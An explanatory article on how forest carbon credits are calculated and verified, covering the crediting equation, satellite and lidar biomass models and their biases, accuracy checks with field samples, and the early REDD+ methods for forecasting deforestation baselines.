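# Machine Learning as the Verifier of Forest Carbon Credits, and What Its Failures Show About Oversight

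## How a forest carbon credit is certified and where models enter

A forest carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a forest project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Landowners and specialist firms called project developers sell the credits. Companies buy them, mostly to count against their own emissions, and a credit used this way is called an offset. No one can measure the tonne directly, so its existence is inferred from models that estimate how much forest stands on the land, how much carbon the trees hold, and how much of that carbon would have been lost if no one had paid. Some of these models are machine-learning systems trained on satellite images and laser scans, and others are just regional averages. Sellers earn more when the estimates are high, and a buyer who only needs to satisfy a regulator loses nothing by this. Forest credits are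 therefore an example of models certifying claims for people with a financial stake in the result, and their record of failures is long enough to study.

### Buyers, and what an empty credit does

*Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical sale. An oil refinery under an emissions limit pays a forest owner to log less or later, and the refinery then emits more than its limit would otherwise allow. Suppose it buys 100 credits and emits 100 extra tonnes. If the forest holds 100 tonnes more than it would have without the payment, the trade adds nothing to the atmosphere. If the forest holds only 40 tonnes more, the trade adds 60 tonnes.

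An offset therefore works only if its climate benefit would not have occurred without the payment, a requirement called additionality. A forest that its owner would have left standing anyway stores as much carbon as one that the payment saved, but paying for it does not offset the refinery's emissions. The 2016 text of the California Air Resources Board (CARB) regulations requires the tonne behind each offset to be "real, additional, quantifiable, permanent, verifiable, and enforceable".

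California runs a compliance market, where companies buy credits to meet a legal obligation. Its cap-and-trade programme, which the legislature renamed cap-and-invest in 2025, issues a limited number of allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne, to large polluters that account for about 80% of the state's emissions. A company can meet up to 6% of its obligation with offsets instead. Until recently, using an offset did not reduce the number of allowances, so an empty credit meant an extra tonne of emissions. A 2025 law requires the state to remove one allowance from the following year's budget for every offset a company uses (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025). CARB adopted the matching rules in May 2026, and they took effect on 1 September. An empty credit still lets a company emit an extra tonne this year, but companies under the cap must together emit a tonne less the next year. The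 promised forest benefit is still lost, but total emissions do not rise. The over-crediting that researchers have documented in California happened under the old rules.

Australia's Safeguard Mechanism sets an emissions limit for every facility that emits more than 100,000 tonnes a year, and most of these limits fall by 4.9% annually. (The scheme calls the limit a "baseline", which has a different meaning in forest crediting.) A facility over its limit can surrender Australian carbon credit units. According to the Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights*, facilities surrendered 10.8 million units for that year, up from 7.6 million the year before. About 34% came from human-induced regeneration, a method that credits the regrowth of native forest, and 19% from avoided deforestation, so forest credits covered about 5.7 million tonnes of emissions above the limits.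 The regulator subtracts surrendered units when it reports net emissions, so the net figure is too low if some of those credits don't represent real carbon savings. Reported net emissions were 120.3 million tonnes, while the facilities physically released 132.8 million.

The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, runs a carbon credit scheme for airlines called CORSIA (the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation). According to GreenAir News, the scheme measures the sector's growth against 85% of its 2019 emissions, and governments apply the resulting growth factor to each airline's emissions to find how many credits it owes. ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026) reports estimates from the airline association IATA that airlines will need credits to cover 169.5 to 214.8 million tonnes of emissions for 2024–2026. The credits are due by January 2028, but only about 43 million eligible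 ones are available. This shortage gives both airlines and sellers a reason to want more credits approved. ICAO has so far limited which forest credits qualify. Under its *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Units* (2026), forest projects in developing countries with REDD+ programmes generally do not qualify if they expect more than 7,000 credits a year, unless they are included in a larger jurisdiction's accounts or use one of a short list of methods. (REDD+ is the umbrella term for earning credits mainly by reducing tropical deforestation and forest degradation.) Credits from ART, a programme that credits whole countries and large regions, do qualify if the host government authorises them.

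In the voluntary market, companies buy credits by choice, often to support a claim of carbon neutrality. A credit with no real climate benefit does harm in this market to the extent that the company bought it instead of making a real cut in emissions. RMI's *Can We Count on Forest Carbon Credits?* attributes 44% of all voluntary credits issued up to 2022, more than 680 million tonnes, to forests.

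Much of the best evidence on whether forest credits are sound comes from these voluntary projects, especially REDD+ projects in the tropics, where satellites have recorded clearing for decades and researchers can compare a project with land outside it. Several such comparisons have found heavy over-crediting. These findings apply to compliance markets only to the extent that those markets use similar methods. There is separate evidence for California and Australia, while CORSIA's rules exclude many projects of the kind researchers have studied most.

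### The crediting equation

Registries, the bodies that approve crediting rules and issue credits, word those rules differently, but for a project that protects standing forest the underlying sum is much the same. It starts from the baseline, the estimate of what would have happened to the forest without the project. From the baseline emissions one subtracts the emissions that did occur on the project land, and then leakage, the emissions that the project pushed elsewhere. Leakage happens when loggers move to the next valley, or when a fall in timber supply raises prices and tempts other owners to cut. Two percentage deductions follow, one for uncertainty and one for a reserve against later losses:

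credits for sale = (B − P − L) × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

B stands for baseline emissions, P for project emissions, L for leakage, u for the uncertainty deduction and r for the share of credits that goes into the reserve. Methods differ on exactly where u and r apply. The reserve, or buffer pool, works like insurance. The project earns those credits but cannot sell them, and the registry cancels some of them if fire or clearing later destroys credited carbon.

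In an invented project of 1,000 hectares, each hectare carries 230 tonnes of aboveground biomass, the dry mass of living vegetation above the soil. About 47% of that, or 108 tonnes, is carbon. Each tonne of carbon corresponds to 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each hectare accounts for roughly 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The developer's baseline predicts that 20 hectares will be cleared in a year, or 8,000 tonnes. Satellite images show that 5 hectares were cleared, or 2,000 tonnes, so the apparent benefit is 6,000 tonnes. Deducting 10% for leakage leaves 5,400 tonnes, and deducting 10% of that for uncertainty leaves 4,860. If 20% of the resulting credits go into the reserve, the developer has 3,888 to sell and 972 in the reserve.

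Now change only the baseline.

| Clearing predicted without the project | Apparent benefit (tonnes of CO₂) | Credits for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hectares | 0 | 0 |
| 10 hectares | 2,000 | 1,296 |
| 20 hectares | 6,000 | 3,888 |
| 30 hectares | 10,000 | 6,480 |

The forest is the same in every row. If 10 hectares is the right figure and the developer used 20, the project sells three credits for each one it earned. Its over-crediting ratio, the credited benefit divided by an independent estimate of the benefit, is 3.

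The baseline matters this much because credits are calculated from a difference. A relative error in the baseline is multiplied by B / (B − P) in the result. In the example, that factor is 8,000 / 6,000, so a baseline 10% too high yields about 13% too many credits. For a project that only reduces clearing from 20 hectares to 18, the factor is 10, and the same 10% error doubles the credits. By contrast, an estimate of carbon per hectare that is 10% too high yields only 10% too many credits.

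The deductions could absorb some of this, but in practice they have been small. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, a sharply critical review, cite a survey of 75 avoided-deforestation projects, which deducted on average 2.6% for clearing that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for leakage through markets. A separate study estimated average leakage in the forest sector at 39.6%. At that rate, the invented project would sell about 2,600 credits instead of 3,888. The estimates behind that average ranged from −10% to 100%, so it is a poor guide to any single project, but it makes the combined 7% deduction look optimistic.

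The uncertainty deduction can be just as small. *Verra's consolidated REDD methodology*, by the rating agency Calyx Global, examines a 2023 draft of new deforestation rules from Verra, a large registry in the voluntary market. It reports that under the draft, an uncertainty of ±50% in the cleared area adds only 13% to the hectares counted as cleared. In the example, that would raise the counted area from 5 hectares to 5.65 and reduce the apparent benefit from 6,000 tonnes to 5,740.

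### From enrolment to issue

Certification begins when a landowner or developer offers a piece of land and picks an approved crediting method for it. The registry, which may be a private body such as Verra or a government agency, writes the eligibility rules but does not choose the land. This step needs no model, but it determines which forests later models will be used to assess, and owners know things about their land that a registry cannot see. West and colleagues warn that projects tend to appear in places that face little threat, such as remote forests, and still claim credit for saving them. Economists call the tendency of sellers to enter land that the rules over-reward adverse selection, though selective enrolment is a plainer name.

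The developer then has to determine how much forest there is. A classifier, usually a learned model, labels each patch of the satellite images as forest or not forest and flags changes between dates. The developer chooses the images and the classifier from those the method permits.

Surveyors used to estimate the carbon in that forest by measuring trees in sample plots and extending the average to the whole area. Even this method uses a small learned model, a regression that converts trunk diameter into biomass. RMI describes a newer method that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to record the height and volume of the canopy. A machine-learning model trained on lidar and field plots then extends the estimate across the landscape at low cost. Here too, the developer generally chooses the model, often from commercial products whose workings are private.

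Schemes differ most in which model they use for the baseline and who chooses it. In a traditional REDD+ project, the developer estimates how fast the project's forest would have been cleared by selecting a reference area and projecting its past clearing forward, sometimes with a simulation of where the clearing would spread. West and colleagues consider these choices open to manipulation, because a forecast of more clearing earns more credits. Some newer methods give the task to the registry. In California, a developer submits a scenario of future harvests, but the state sets a floor for it based on the average carbon in the region's forests. For regeneration projects in Australia, which are credited for regrowth instead of avoided clearing, the government supplies FullCAM, a simulation of how trees grow and decay.

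An accredited auditor, usually a firm that the developer hires and pays, checks the project's design before registration and its results afterwards. In Verra's programme, these checks build on ISO 14064 and ISO 14065, which the *VCS Program Guide* names as core requirements. The auditor works mainly from the developer's documents, data and model output, and seldom runs an alternative model of its own.

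Finally, the registry reviews the file, sets the reserve and issues the credits. The model at this stage is a scoring procedure that turns risks such as fire, weak land rights and political change into a percentage. The registry writes the procedure, but the developer often fills it in and the auditor checks the answers. West and colleagues judge that these scores are often too low.

### Averages, simulations and learned models

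The word "model" refers to very different things in these steps. Learned models have parameters fitted to data, and they range from the regression on trunk diameters to deep neural networks applied to satellite images. California's floor is a simple average. FullCAM is a process model, which simulates growth and decay from scientific equations and is calibrated with field data. The documented failures involve all three kinds, so they should not all be attributed to machine learning.

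These categories overlap somewhat. A statistician could call an average a regression without predictors, and a process model calibrated to field plots has learned something from them. Separating them still helps trace a fault. If a regional average credits naturally dense forest as though its owner had made it dense, the fault comes from a coarse rule and from sellers who found that it favored them, not from machine learning. A learned model could have a similar fault if it overlooks some feature of the land that sellers can see, but that is an argument by analogy and needs its own evidence. A process model can go wrong when someone applies it to land unlike the plots used to calibrate it. Direct evidence about machine learning has to come from uses of fitted models, such as biomass maps, some deforestation forecasts and predictions of timber harvests.

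### What a field crew can check

The biomass in a forest has a true value, so a registry that doubts a model's estimate can have it checked. A crew can measure the trees in a new set of plots in the project forest and compare the results with the model's figure. An analyst can also hold some plots back during training and test the model on them. Both tests cost money and leave some sampling error.

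Once the project begins, the forest without the project does not exist, so no crew can measure the baseline or count the 20 hectares that the developer expected to be cleared. Badgley and colleagues make the same point when they explain why the additionality of whole projects is so hard to evaluate. The baseline can only be tested indirectly, by checking how well a forecasting model reproduces past clearing or by observing similar land that has no project. West and colleagues favour the comparison with other land, though they concede that its results depend on data quality and on the analyst's choices. They put less trust in the fit to past clearing, since a model can match ten years of history and still fail to anticipate a new government or a change in the economy. Both tests produce another estimate, which a developer can dispute with a further model.

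Leakage is only partly observable, because satellites show clearing outside a project's boundary but not whether the project caused it. It can take decades of fires and logging to find out whether the reserve is large enough, and losses after the project has ended are discovered only if someone is still monitoring the forest.

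## Measuring forest area and carbon from satellites

Forest area and carbon density are the quantities in the crediting equation that a crew can check on the ground, so they are where learned models are most likely to prove trustworthy. The models have improved considerably since 2025, but their remaining errors follow patterns that affect credits. A forest-loss map can badly misstate the total area lost even when it classifies almost every pixel correctly. Biomass maps tend to overestimate carbon in sparse forest and underestimate it in dense forest.

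### From pixels to a map of forest loss

A satellite image is a grid of pixels. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels as small as 10 by 10 metres. For each pixel, the sensor records how strongly the ground reflects light in about a dozen wavelength bands, several of them invisible. Leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, while bare soil shows much less contrast between the two. Radar satellites add a signal that passes through cloud.

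To turn this into a map, an analyst collects pixels whose true state she knows from field visits or sharper photographs, and fits a classifier to them. One popular classifier, the random forest, consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the pixel's brightness, and the most common answer among the trees becomes the pixel's label. A neural network can also use the surrounding pixels, so the straight edge of a new field can count as evidence of clearing. To find clearing, the classifier compares images from different dates and computes a score for each pixel. The analyst maps pixels that score above a chosen cut-off as lost forest. A lower cut-off catches more real clearing but also flags more standing forest.

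In most forests only a small share of the land changes in any year, so a map can have high overall accuracy and still badly misstate the area lost. Suppose farmers clear 1,000 hectares of a 100,000-hectare forest. If a classifier detects 80% of the clearing (800 hectares) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000 hectares (990 hectares), its map shows 1,790 hectares of loss, which is 79% too much. The map's overall accuracy is still 98.8%, slightly below the 99% that a map showing no clearing would score.

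More than half of the land flagged as cleared is standing forest, because there is so much standing forest to misclassify. Without false alarms, the map would show 800 hectares of clearing, which is too little. Counting pixels gives the right total only if the area of missed clearing happens to equal the area of false alarms.

The effect on credits depends on where the errors fall. False alarms inside a project raise its counted emissions and cost the developer money. The invented 1,000-hectare project in the previous section lost 5 hectares, but this classifier would map about 14, and the apparent benefit would drop from 6,000 tonnes to about 2,400. False alarms in the reference area raise the baseline and earn the developer money. If one classifier covers two areas of equal size with the same error rates, the false alarms cancel in the subtraction, but the benefit still comes out about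 a fifth too low. Error rates often differ, though, because one area is cloudier, steeper, or has trees that drop their leaves in the dry season. Partly for this reason, researchers who evaluate projects disagree over which forest map to use.

### Correcting the total with checked points

An analyst can correct the total by checking a random sample of points. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, explains that this check is valid because the points are chosen at random, not because of any assumption about the model. The guide recommends stratified sampling, which means drawing separate samples from each class on the map. A plain random sample would contain very few clearings.

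In the example, an interpreter might use sharp aerial photographs to examine 500 random points on land mapped as cleared and 500 on land mapped as intact. She should find real clearing at about 224 points in the first group and at one point in the second. The two groups represent 1,790 and 98,210 hectares, so the estimate is:

1,790 × 224/500 + 98,210 × 1/500 = 802 + 196 = 998 hectares

This is very close to the true 1,000, but partly by luck. The 95% margin of error is roughly 400 hectares either way, and nearly all of it comes from the one missed clearing in the interpreter's sample, which represents 196 hectares. If she had found two, the estimate would have been almost 1,200. For rare classes such as deforestation, the guide suggests sampling a belt around the mapped clearings separately. This helps because missed clearings are often next to ones the classifier found. If 180 of the 200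 missed hectares are in a belt of 5,000 hectares, and she moves half of her second group of points there, the margin shrinks to about 220 hectares.

Even this poor map helps, because a thousand random points without it would leave a margin of error of about 620 hectares. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) reports the same kind of gain with real data from the Brazilian Amazon. With 1,386 checked points, three ways of combining a forest-change map with the sample all gave narrower intervals than the sample alone. Counting the map's pixels also gave a total inside the intervals, so this map had little bias, but establishing that required the sample.

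The correction adjusts the total area but leaves every pixel on the map unchanged, as *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) points out. Better local maps would need reference data from each country or region, especially where smallholders farm. A registry that has the corrected total for a whole country still can't tell from it whether the map is right inside one project's boundary.

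### From tree trunks to a carbon map

Estimating carbon requires a longer chain of models than estimating area. The only direct way to find a tree's biomass is to fell it and weigh it, as Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues note in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026). Foresters instead estimate biomass from trunk diameter, and sometimes height, using allometric equations, which are regressions previously fitted to felled trees. One public database lists thousands of these equations.

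The choice of equation makes a large difference. In *ReforesTree*, Reiersen, Dao and colleagues (2022) measured trees on six small carbon-offset sites in Ecuador and used separate equations for different kinds of plant. For a trunk 10 centimetres thick, these equations give about 4 kilograms for a banana plant, 12 for a cacao tree and 26 for a timber tree.

The next steps extend the plots across the landscape. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026), by a team based mainly at Brazilian universities, is a clear recent example. Crews measured every woody stem at least 5 centimetres thick in 124 plots of 30 by 30 metres. An allometric equation turned the measurements into biomass, and the team converted that to carbon. Drones and aircraft then scanned the same plots with lidar to find the average height of the canopy. The team fitted a curve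 to the results:

carbon in tonnes per hectare = 0.89 × (canopy height in metres)^1.645

A canopy 10 metres high corresponds to about 39 tonnes of carbon per hectare and one 20 metres high to about 123, so doubling the height roughly triples the carbon. The curve explains 76% of the variation between plots. The rest comes from factors other than height, such as wood density.

Lidar flights are too expensive to cover the whole region, so a neural network estimates canopy height where there is no lidar. The team trained it on lidar from São Paulo state, with Sentinel-2 images, two kinds of radar and an elevation model as inputs. The network then predicted height for every 10-metre pixel of the Atlantic Forest, and the curve, which is based on 124 plots totalling 11 hectares, converted height to carbon. This gave an estimate of 1,944 million tonnes of carbon on 28.3 million hectares of forest.

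Other teams train their models on biomass directly. Sialelli and colleagues use estimates from GEDI, a NASA laser instrument on the International Space Station that samples spots about 25 metres wide. GEDI's biomass estimates come from a model calibrated on field plots, so testing against them measures how well one model reproduces another. Any error in the tree equations carries through to all of these estimates, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

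### Saturation and the pull toward the average

Once a canopy closes, extra wood in the trunks hardly changes how the forest looks from above, and the satellite signal levels off, an effect called saturation. It affects optical images and short-wavelength radar most, because short radar waves scatter off leaves and twigs. Longer radar waves reach the larger branches and trunks, so their signal keeps responding to added wood in denser forest.

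Saturation makes forests with different biomass look alike. A model trained to minimise average error predicts close to the average biomass of those forests, so it rates the densest too low and the thinnest too high. This happens even when training goes perfectly. If a model always predicts the true average for forests that look alike, the slope of its predictions plotted against the true values equals R², the share of the variation that the model explains.

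Suppose R² is 0.7 and the average forest holds 150 tonnes of biomass per hectare. On average, the map then shows 0.7 times the true value plus 45 tonnes. It is correct for a forest with 150 tonnes per hectare, but it shows 255 for a forest with 300 and 80 for a forest with 50. If logging reduces a forest from 300 tonnes per hectare to 50, the map shows a loss of 175 tonnes instead of 250. An owner whose forest holds 50 tonnes per hectare would get credit for 60% more carbon than is there, while an owner of old, dense forest would get too little credit.

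The test results in *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* show this pattern. The mapped heights are on average only 0.19 metres, or 1.2%, too low over all test pixels, but the errors look very different when sorted by true height.

| Canopy height from lidar | Approximate biomass (t/ha) | Share of test pixels | Average error in mapped height | Approximate error in carbon |
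|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 45 | 17.8% | +1.25 m (+19%) | +33% |
| 10–20 m | 170 | 58.1% | +0.25 m (+2%) | +3% |
| 20–30 m | 335 | 22.7% | −2.00 m (−9%) | −14% |
| 30–40 m | 580 | 1.4% | −6.47 m (−20%) | −31% |
| Over 40 m | 1,000 | 0.1% | −16.38 m (−36%) | −52% |

The biomass and carbon columns come from applying the team's curve to the average height in each class. The tallest field plot was 24 metres high, so the last two rows extrapolate well beyond the data. The carbon errors are larger than the height errors because the curve rises more steeply than height does.

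Averaging over a larger area does not remove this bias. When the team merged the 10-metre pixels into 30-metre ones, the typical error (here and below, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight) fell from 3.05 to 2.58 metres, but the average bias stayed the same. The near-zero average bias also depends on São Paulo's mix of short and tall forest. Carbon estimates would be too high for a project that is mostly young regrowth.

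A single error figure can therefore mislead. The best model in the tests by Sialelli and colleagues has a typical error of 50.8 tonnes per hectare, compared with 53.7 for the previous state of the art. But about two thirds of the test samples hold less than 50 tonnes per hectare, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy in the dense forests where most avoided-deforestation projects generate the credits they sell. The team compared three models by biomass range, and above 200 tonnes per hectare all three underestimated by more as biomass rose, though the best model did so least. A version of that model had a typical error against GEDI of 104 tonnes per hectare in an area of rainforest in French Guiana and 38 in a Tanzanian game reserve.

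Some newer models saturate at higher values. *Integrating national forest inventory, airborne lidar, and satellite imagery for wall-to-wall mapping* (Zachmann, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Vibrant Planet that covers the contiguous United States. In the Pacific Northwest, it began to saturate only at around 450 tonnes per hectare, and its predictions varied about as widely as the field measurements did. But across 4,538 field plots with an average of 270 tonnes, the typical error was 218 tonnes, the average prediction was 37.6 tonnes too high, and R² was only 0.17. A map can have the right mix of thin and dense forest and still put much of it in the wrong places. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because crews measured the plots 6 to 14 years before the satellite took the images, and some of the forest had since burned, fallen or grown.

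### Why change is harder to measure than stock

Subtracting one year's carbon map from another's gives the change in carbon, but the result includes the errors of both maps. If each map has an independent error of 50 tonnes per hectare, the difference has an error of about 71. A clear-cut that removes 250 tonnes per hectare is still detectable, but selective logging that removes 20 is not, and neither is a few years of regrowth, which is what Australia's regeneration projects sell as credits. Errors that recur in both years partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.8, the error of the difference falls to about 32 tonnes per hectare, still more than the change from selective logging.

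A model's estimates can also shift between years while the forest stays the same. Sialelli and colleagues trained a model on 2019 data and tested it on 2020 data. Its typical error was 59.1 tonnes per hectare, compared with 52.2 for a model trained on 2020 data. They then replaced the raw inputs with embeddings, compact numerical summaries of a whole year of satellite observations, produced by a large pre-trained model called AlphaEarth Foundations. This almost closed the gap, with errors of 52.2 and 51.1. Better inputs can solve part of the problem, at least over one year.

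Another approach is to train a model on measured change instead of subtracting one map from another. Araza, de Bruin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial predictions and uncertainties of forest carbon fluxes for carbon accounting*, did this for Brazil, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Sweden and the United States, using places that crews or aircraft had surveyed twice. Their models explained between 16% and 71% of the variation in carbon change from 2010 to 2018. The researchers warn that such maps tend to understate losses because of saturation, and that thinning and gradual degradation are hard to distinguish from noise.

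Projects that sell credits for avoided deforestation can get around much of this problem because they usually multiply the cleared area by an average carbon density rather than subtracting one biomass map from another. Projects that sell credits for regrowth, lighter logging or reduced degradation cannot avoid the problem this way.

### Tests on neighbouring land

Testing a model on held-back data can overstate its accuracy if those data come from places close to the training data. Neighbouring patches of forest share soil, weather, species and often a satellite image, so a model can score well on a patch because it was trained on the one next to it.

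In the Atlantic Forest project, 99% of the test patches share an edge with a training patch. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* reports this and adds tests at three separate sites. The average absolute error in height was 2.26 metres on the test patches and 2.82, 3.48 and 5.47 metres at the separate sites. Distance from the training data explains only part of the difference, because the separate sites also have taller forest, and two of the lidar surveys are seven and nine years older than the map.

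At the site in Santa Catarina, in southern Brazil, the map overestimates canopy height by 2.11 metres, or 12%, which the curve converts into about 20% too much carbon. Seven years of growth may explain some of the excess. A developer there could still overstate carbon by that much while truthfully citing the map's excellent overall accuracy.

Global maps can be less accurate. The team also tested a canopy map from Meta and the World Resources Institute, which underestimated canopy height by an average of 42% in an old eucalyptus forest in São Paulo state. Lidar showed that 49% of the pixels there were taller than 30 metres, compared with 0.5% on the global map.

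A stricter test withholds a whole region. When Sialelli and colleagues trained a model on AlphaEarth embeddings without any data from Africa, its typical error there was 35.1 tonnes per hectare, compared with 29.2 for a model trained only on African data. For South Asia, the error rose from 69.4 to 99.3 tonnes, mostly because of dense forest. Adding land cover, terrain and coordinates to the inputs lowered it to 80.9. Araza and colleagues found that their reference data gave no support for between 6% and 47% of the vegetated area, depending on the country, because conditions there were too unlike those at any surveyed site.

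Even when test and training sites are kept apart, a test can overstate a model's accuracy if its reference values are themselves estimates. Zachmann and colleagues separated their test tiles from the training tiles by assigning whole 15-kilometre squares to one set or the other. On the test tiles, their model explained at least 78% of the variation in every forest attribute. But the reference values for biomass on those tiles came from another model applied to lidar. On field plots, their model explained only 17% of the variation in biomass, as noted above. They warn against reading the tile results as real-world accuracy.

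Very small projects are especially hard to measure. The six sites in Reiersen and colleagues' study cover 3.2 hectares, and field crews measured 66 tonnes of biomass there. Three global maps gave 89, 331 and 413 tonnes. The map that gave 331 tonnes describes the year 2000, long before the trees were planted, and the one that gave 413 has 9-hectare pixels, far larger than any of the sites. The comparison therefore mostly shows that people can misuse a global map on a small plot. The team's own drone-based model estimated 65 tonnes, but it was trained on the same sites, and its errors at individual sites happened to cancel out. At one site, for example, it estimated 8 tonnes where crews had measured 15.

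### Models that state their own uncertainty

Many models now report a range along with each estimate. These ranges are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as they should. For example, 68% intervals should contain it 68% of the time. In earlier work, Young and Keshav found that the intervals from common methods could contain as few as 19% of the observations. They tried to improve on this in *Neural Processes Maintain Calibrated Biomass Estimates Across Spatiotemporal Gaps and Disturbance* (2026). They hid all GEDI data from 2021, kept a buffer of about 11 kilometres between training and test areas, and had several models predict the missing year in parts of Colombia, Peru and Australia.

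In the Colombian region, the 68% intervals of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, contained 71% of the observations. Young and Keshav also divided each error by the model's estimated uncertainty. The spread of these ratios should be about 1, but for XGBoost it was 5.7, and in areas that had lost more than 30% of their expected biomass that year it was 13. The intervals were adequate in most places but far too narrow in others, especially in the disturbed forest that matters most for credits.

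Their own model, an attentive neural process, bases each prediction on nearby observations and gives a wider range where these are sparse or contradictory. Its spread was 1.2 across the whole Colombian region and 0.9 in the disturbed areas. It did less well in disturbed Peruvian rainforest, where the spread was 1.3 and the predictions were too high by almost half the stated uncertainty, an error that leads to underestimating the loss from clearing.

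Calibration also does not make the errors small. In the Peruvian region, the typical error was 104 tonnes per hectare, slightly worse than XGBoost's 99.5. Calibration does give a registry a realistic estimate of the error on which to base a deduction, but that estimate covers only the difference from GEDI's estimate and leaves out GEDI's own errors.

### The case for learned measurement

The alternative to these maps is field measurement alone, but crews can measure only a tiny part of a large project. Carbon Direct's *Remote Sensing for Forest Carbon* (2025), a consultancy report that Meta commissioned, describes traditional monitoring as costly and in some cases prohibitively so. A satellite model covers every hectare, including land outside the project that the developer has no right to enter or does not want to examine. Estimates of leakage and baselines depend on that land. The image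 archives also go back decades, so an analyst can map what a forest looked like before anyone proposed a project there.

Good maps are also becoming easier to make. Sialelli and colleagues found that a very small neural network using AlphaEarth's ready-made embeddings, with a typical error of 52.2 tonnes per hectare, beat their specialised model trained on the raw satellite data. With training data from only 11 regions, their approach also matched the European Space Agency's global biomass map on independent reference plots, with errors of 44.8 and 45.8 tonnes per hectare respectively. That comparison used averages over cells of 10 by 10 kilometres, so it is better evidence of accuracy for countries and large jurisdictions than for a project of 1,000 hectares.

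Repeatability may be the strongest argument for measuring forests with satellite images and a model. Two field crews can measure the same plot differently, and a developer can choose where to put the plots. The same model run on the same images gives the same estimate, and an auditor can rerun it without visiting the forest. This advantage disappears if the developer uses a private model or is allowed to pick the most favourable of several.

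A map and a field sample also work better together than either alone. If biomass varies between plots with a standard deviation of 90 tonnes per hectare, but the differences between the map and the plots have a standard deviation of only 60, then 40 plots combined with the map estimate the project's average biomass as precisely as 90 plots without it.

### What a certifier should demand

Carbon Direct interviewed nearly 40 participants, including project developers, registries and data providers. It found no agreed standard for calculating or reporting a model's uncertainty, or for deciding where a calibrated model is safe to use. It also recommends that the market agree on what role uncertainty should play in issuing credits, which suggests that practice varies. Statistics offers fairly clear guidance on what a good rule for this would contain.

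The certifier should first require field plots that were not used to build the model. It should choose their locations at random inside the project after the developer has submitted the map, and send a crew that the developer did not choose. Otherwise the developer can tune the map to the plots, or try several maps and keep the one that fits best. For forest loss, checking sample points on high-resolution images can serve the same purpose at lower cost.

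These plots can be used to test the map for local bias. Suppose the developer's map of the 1,000-hectare project shows an average of 250 tonnes of biomass per hectare. At 40 random plots, the crew finds an average of 20 tonnes per hectare less than the map shows, so the corrected average is 230. Without the correction, the project would sell about 9% too many credits.

The certifier should also compare the map with the plots separately for thin and dense forest, because opposite errors can cancel out in a project's average. It should group the plots by their value on the map, because users of a map do not know the forest's true height. The table of errors above groups forest by true height, and *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* warns against using such figures directly as corrections. Many of the tallest trees appear on the map as medium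 ones, so a correction for "tall" pixels would miss them.

Field plots cannot reveal a bias in the tree equation, because crews use the same equation to calculate the plots' biomass. Detecting the bias requires separate evidence from felled trees or detailed ground-based laser scans. The deduction should also include the equation's uncertainty.

The size of the deduction should depend on the error in the project's total carbon. This is much smaller than the error in a single pixel, because random errors cancel over thousands of pixels. But errors that the pixels share don't cancel, so treating all errors as random makes the total look far too certain. If 1,000 one-hectare cells each have an independent error of 30%, the total has an error of about 1%. If they also share an error of 10%, because the curve or the tree equation is off, the total has an error of about 10%, however many cells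 there are. In the Atlantic Forest, the median error in a pixel's carbon is 33%, while the error in the regional average is 3.5%, almost all of it from the shared curve. Both figures are minimums because they leave out errors in mapped height.

In the example, if the differences between plots and map have a standard deviation of 60 tonnes, the corrected average of 230 has a standard error of 60/√40, or about 9.5 tonnes. A registry that wants to be 90% sure of not overstating the carbon would deduct 1.28 times that and credit the forest as if it held 218 tonnes per hectare.

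For projects that sell credits for growth, the error must be compared with the growth, not the whole stock. Suppose the same forest gains 15 tonnes per hectare in five years, and a second survey with new plots is as precise as the first. The error of the difference is then about 13 tonnes per hectare, which is nearly 90% of the growth, even though the error in each survey is only 4% of the stock. Remeasuring the same plots would reduce this error considerably, provided that the developer does not know where they are and cannot treat them better than the rest of the forest.

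In practice, deductions can fall well short of this standard. Verra's 2023 draft adds 13% to the cleared area when the estimate has a range of ±50%. If that range is a 90% confidence interval, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the project cleared more forest than it had to count.

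## Predicting deforestation before it happens

Unlike forest carbon, the clearing that a project prevents cannot be measured, so someone has to predict it. In the first generation of REDD+ projects, developers made the prediction using one of four main methods approved by Verra (VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 and VM0015). According to *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* (Badgley, Allen and Chay, 2025), Verra has issued more than 450 million credits under four such methods, and buyers have already used 290 million of them. In November 2023 Verra released a replacement, VM0048, under which developers no longer make the prediction.

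### From past clearing to a forecast

Land inside a project has little history of clearing, because only land that still has forest can join. The developer therefore picks a reference area, other land whose past clearing should show how fast the project's forest would disappear without the project. An analyst maps the forest there at several dates over roughly the previous ten years, with a classifier or by labelling sample points by eye. IGES, a Japanese research institute, documents one project whose analysts made 15,935 visual observations across five dates.

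The analyst then fits a model to past clearing and extends it into the future. The simplest model projects the average past rate forward. A linear regression continues the past trend, so if clearing was rising, the forecast keeps rising. Other permitted models fit a curve to the trend or relate clearing to population growth.

The last step transfers the forecast to the project. The analyst can apply the same percentage, so if the model predicts the loss of 2% of the reference area, the project is also predicted to lose 2%. The alternative is a risk map, for which a learned model relates past clearings to features such as slope, distance to the nearest road and protected status, and gives every pixel a score. For each year, the software marks the highest-scoring remaining pixels as cleared until it reaches the number of hectares predicted for that year. Only the marked pixels inside the project's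 boundary count towards its baseline. The baseline therefore depends on how the project's pixels rank against all the others in the region, and a modest change in the scores can move a lot of predicted clearing into or out of the project.

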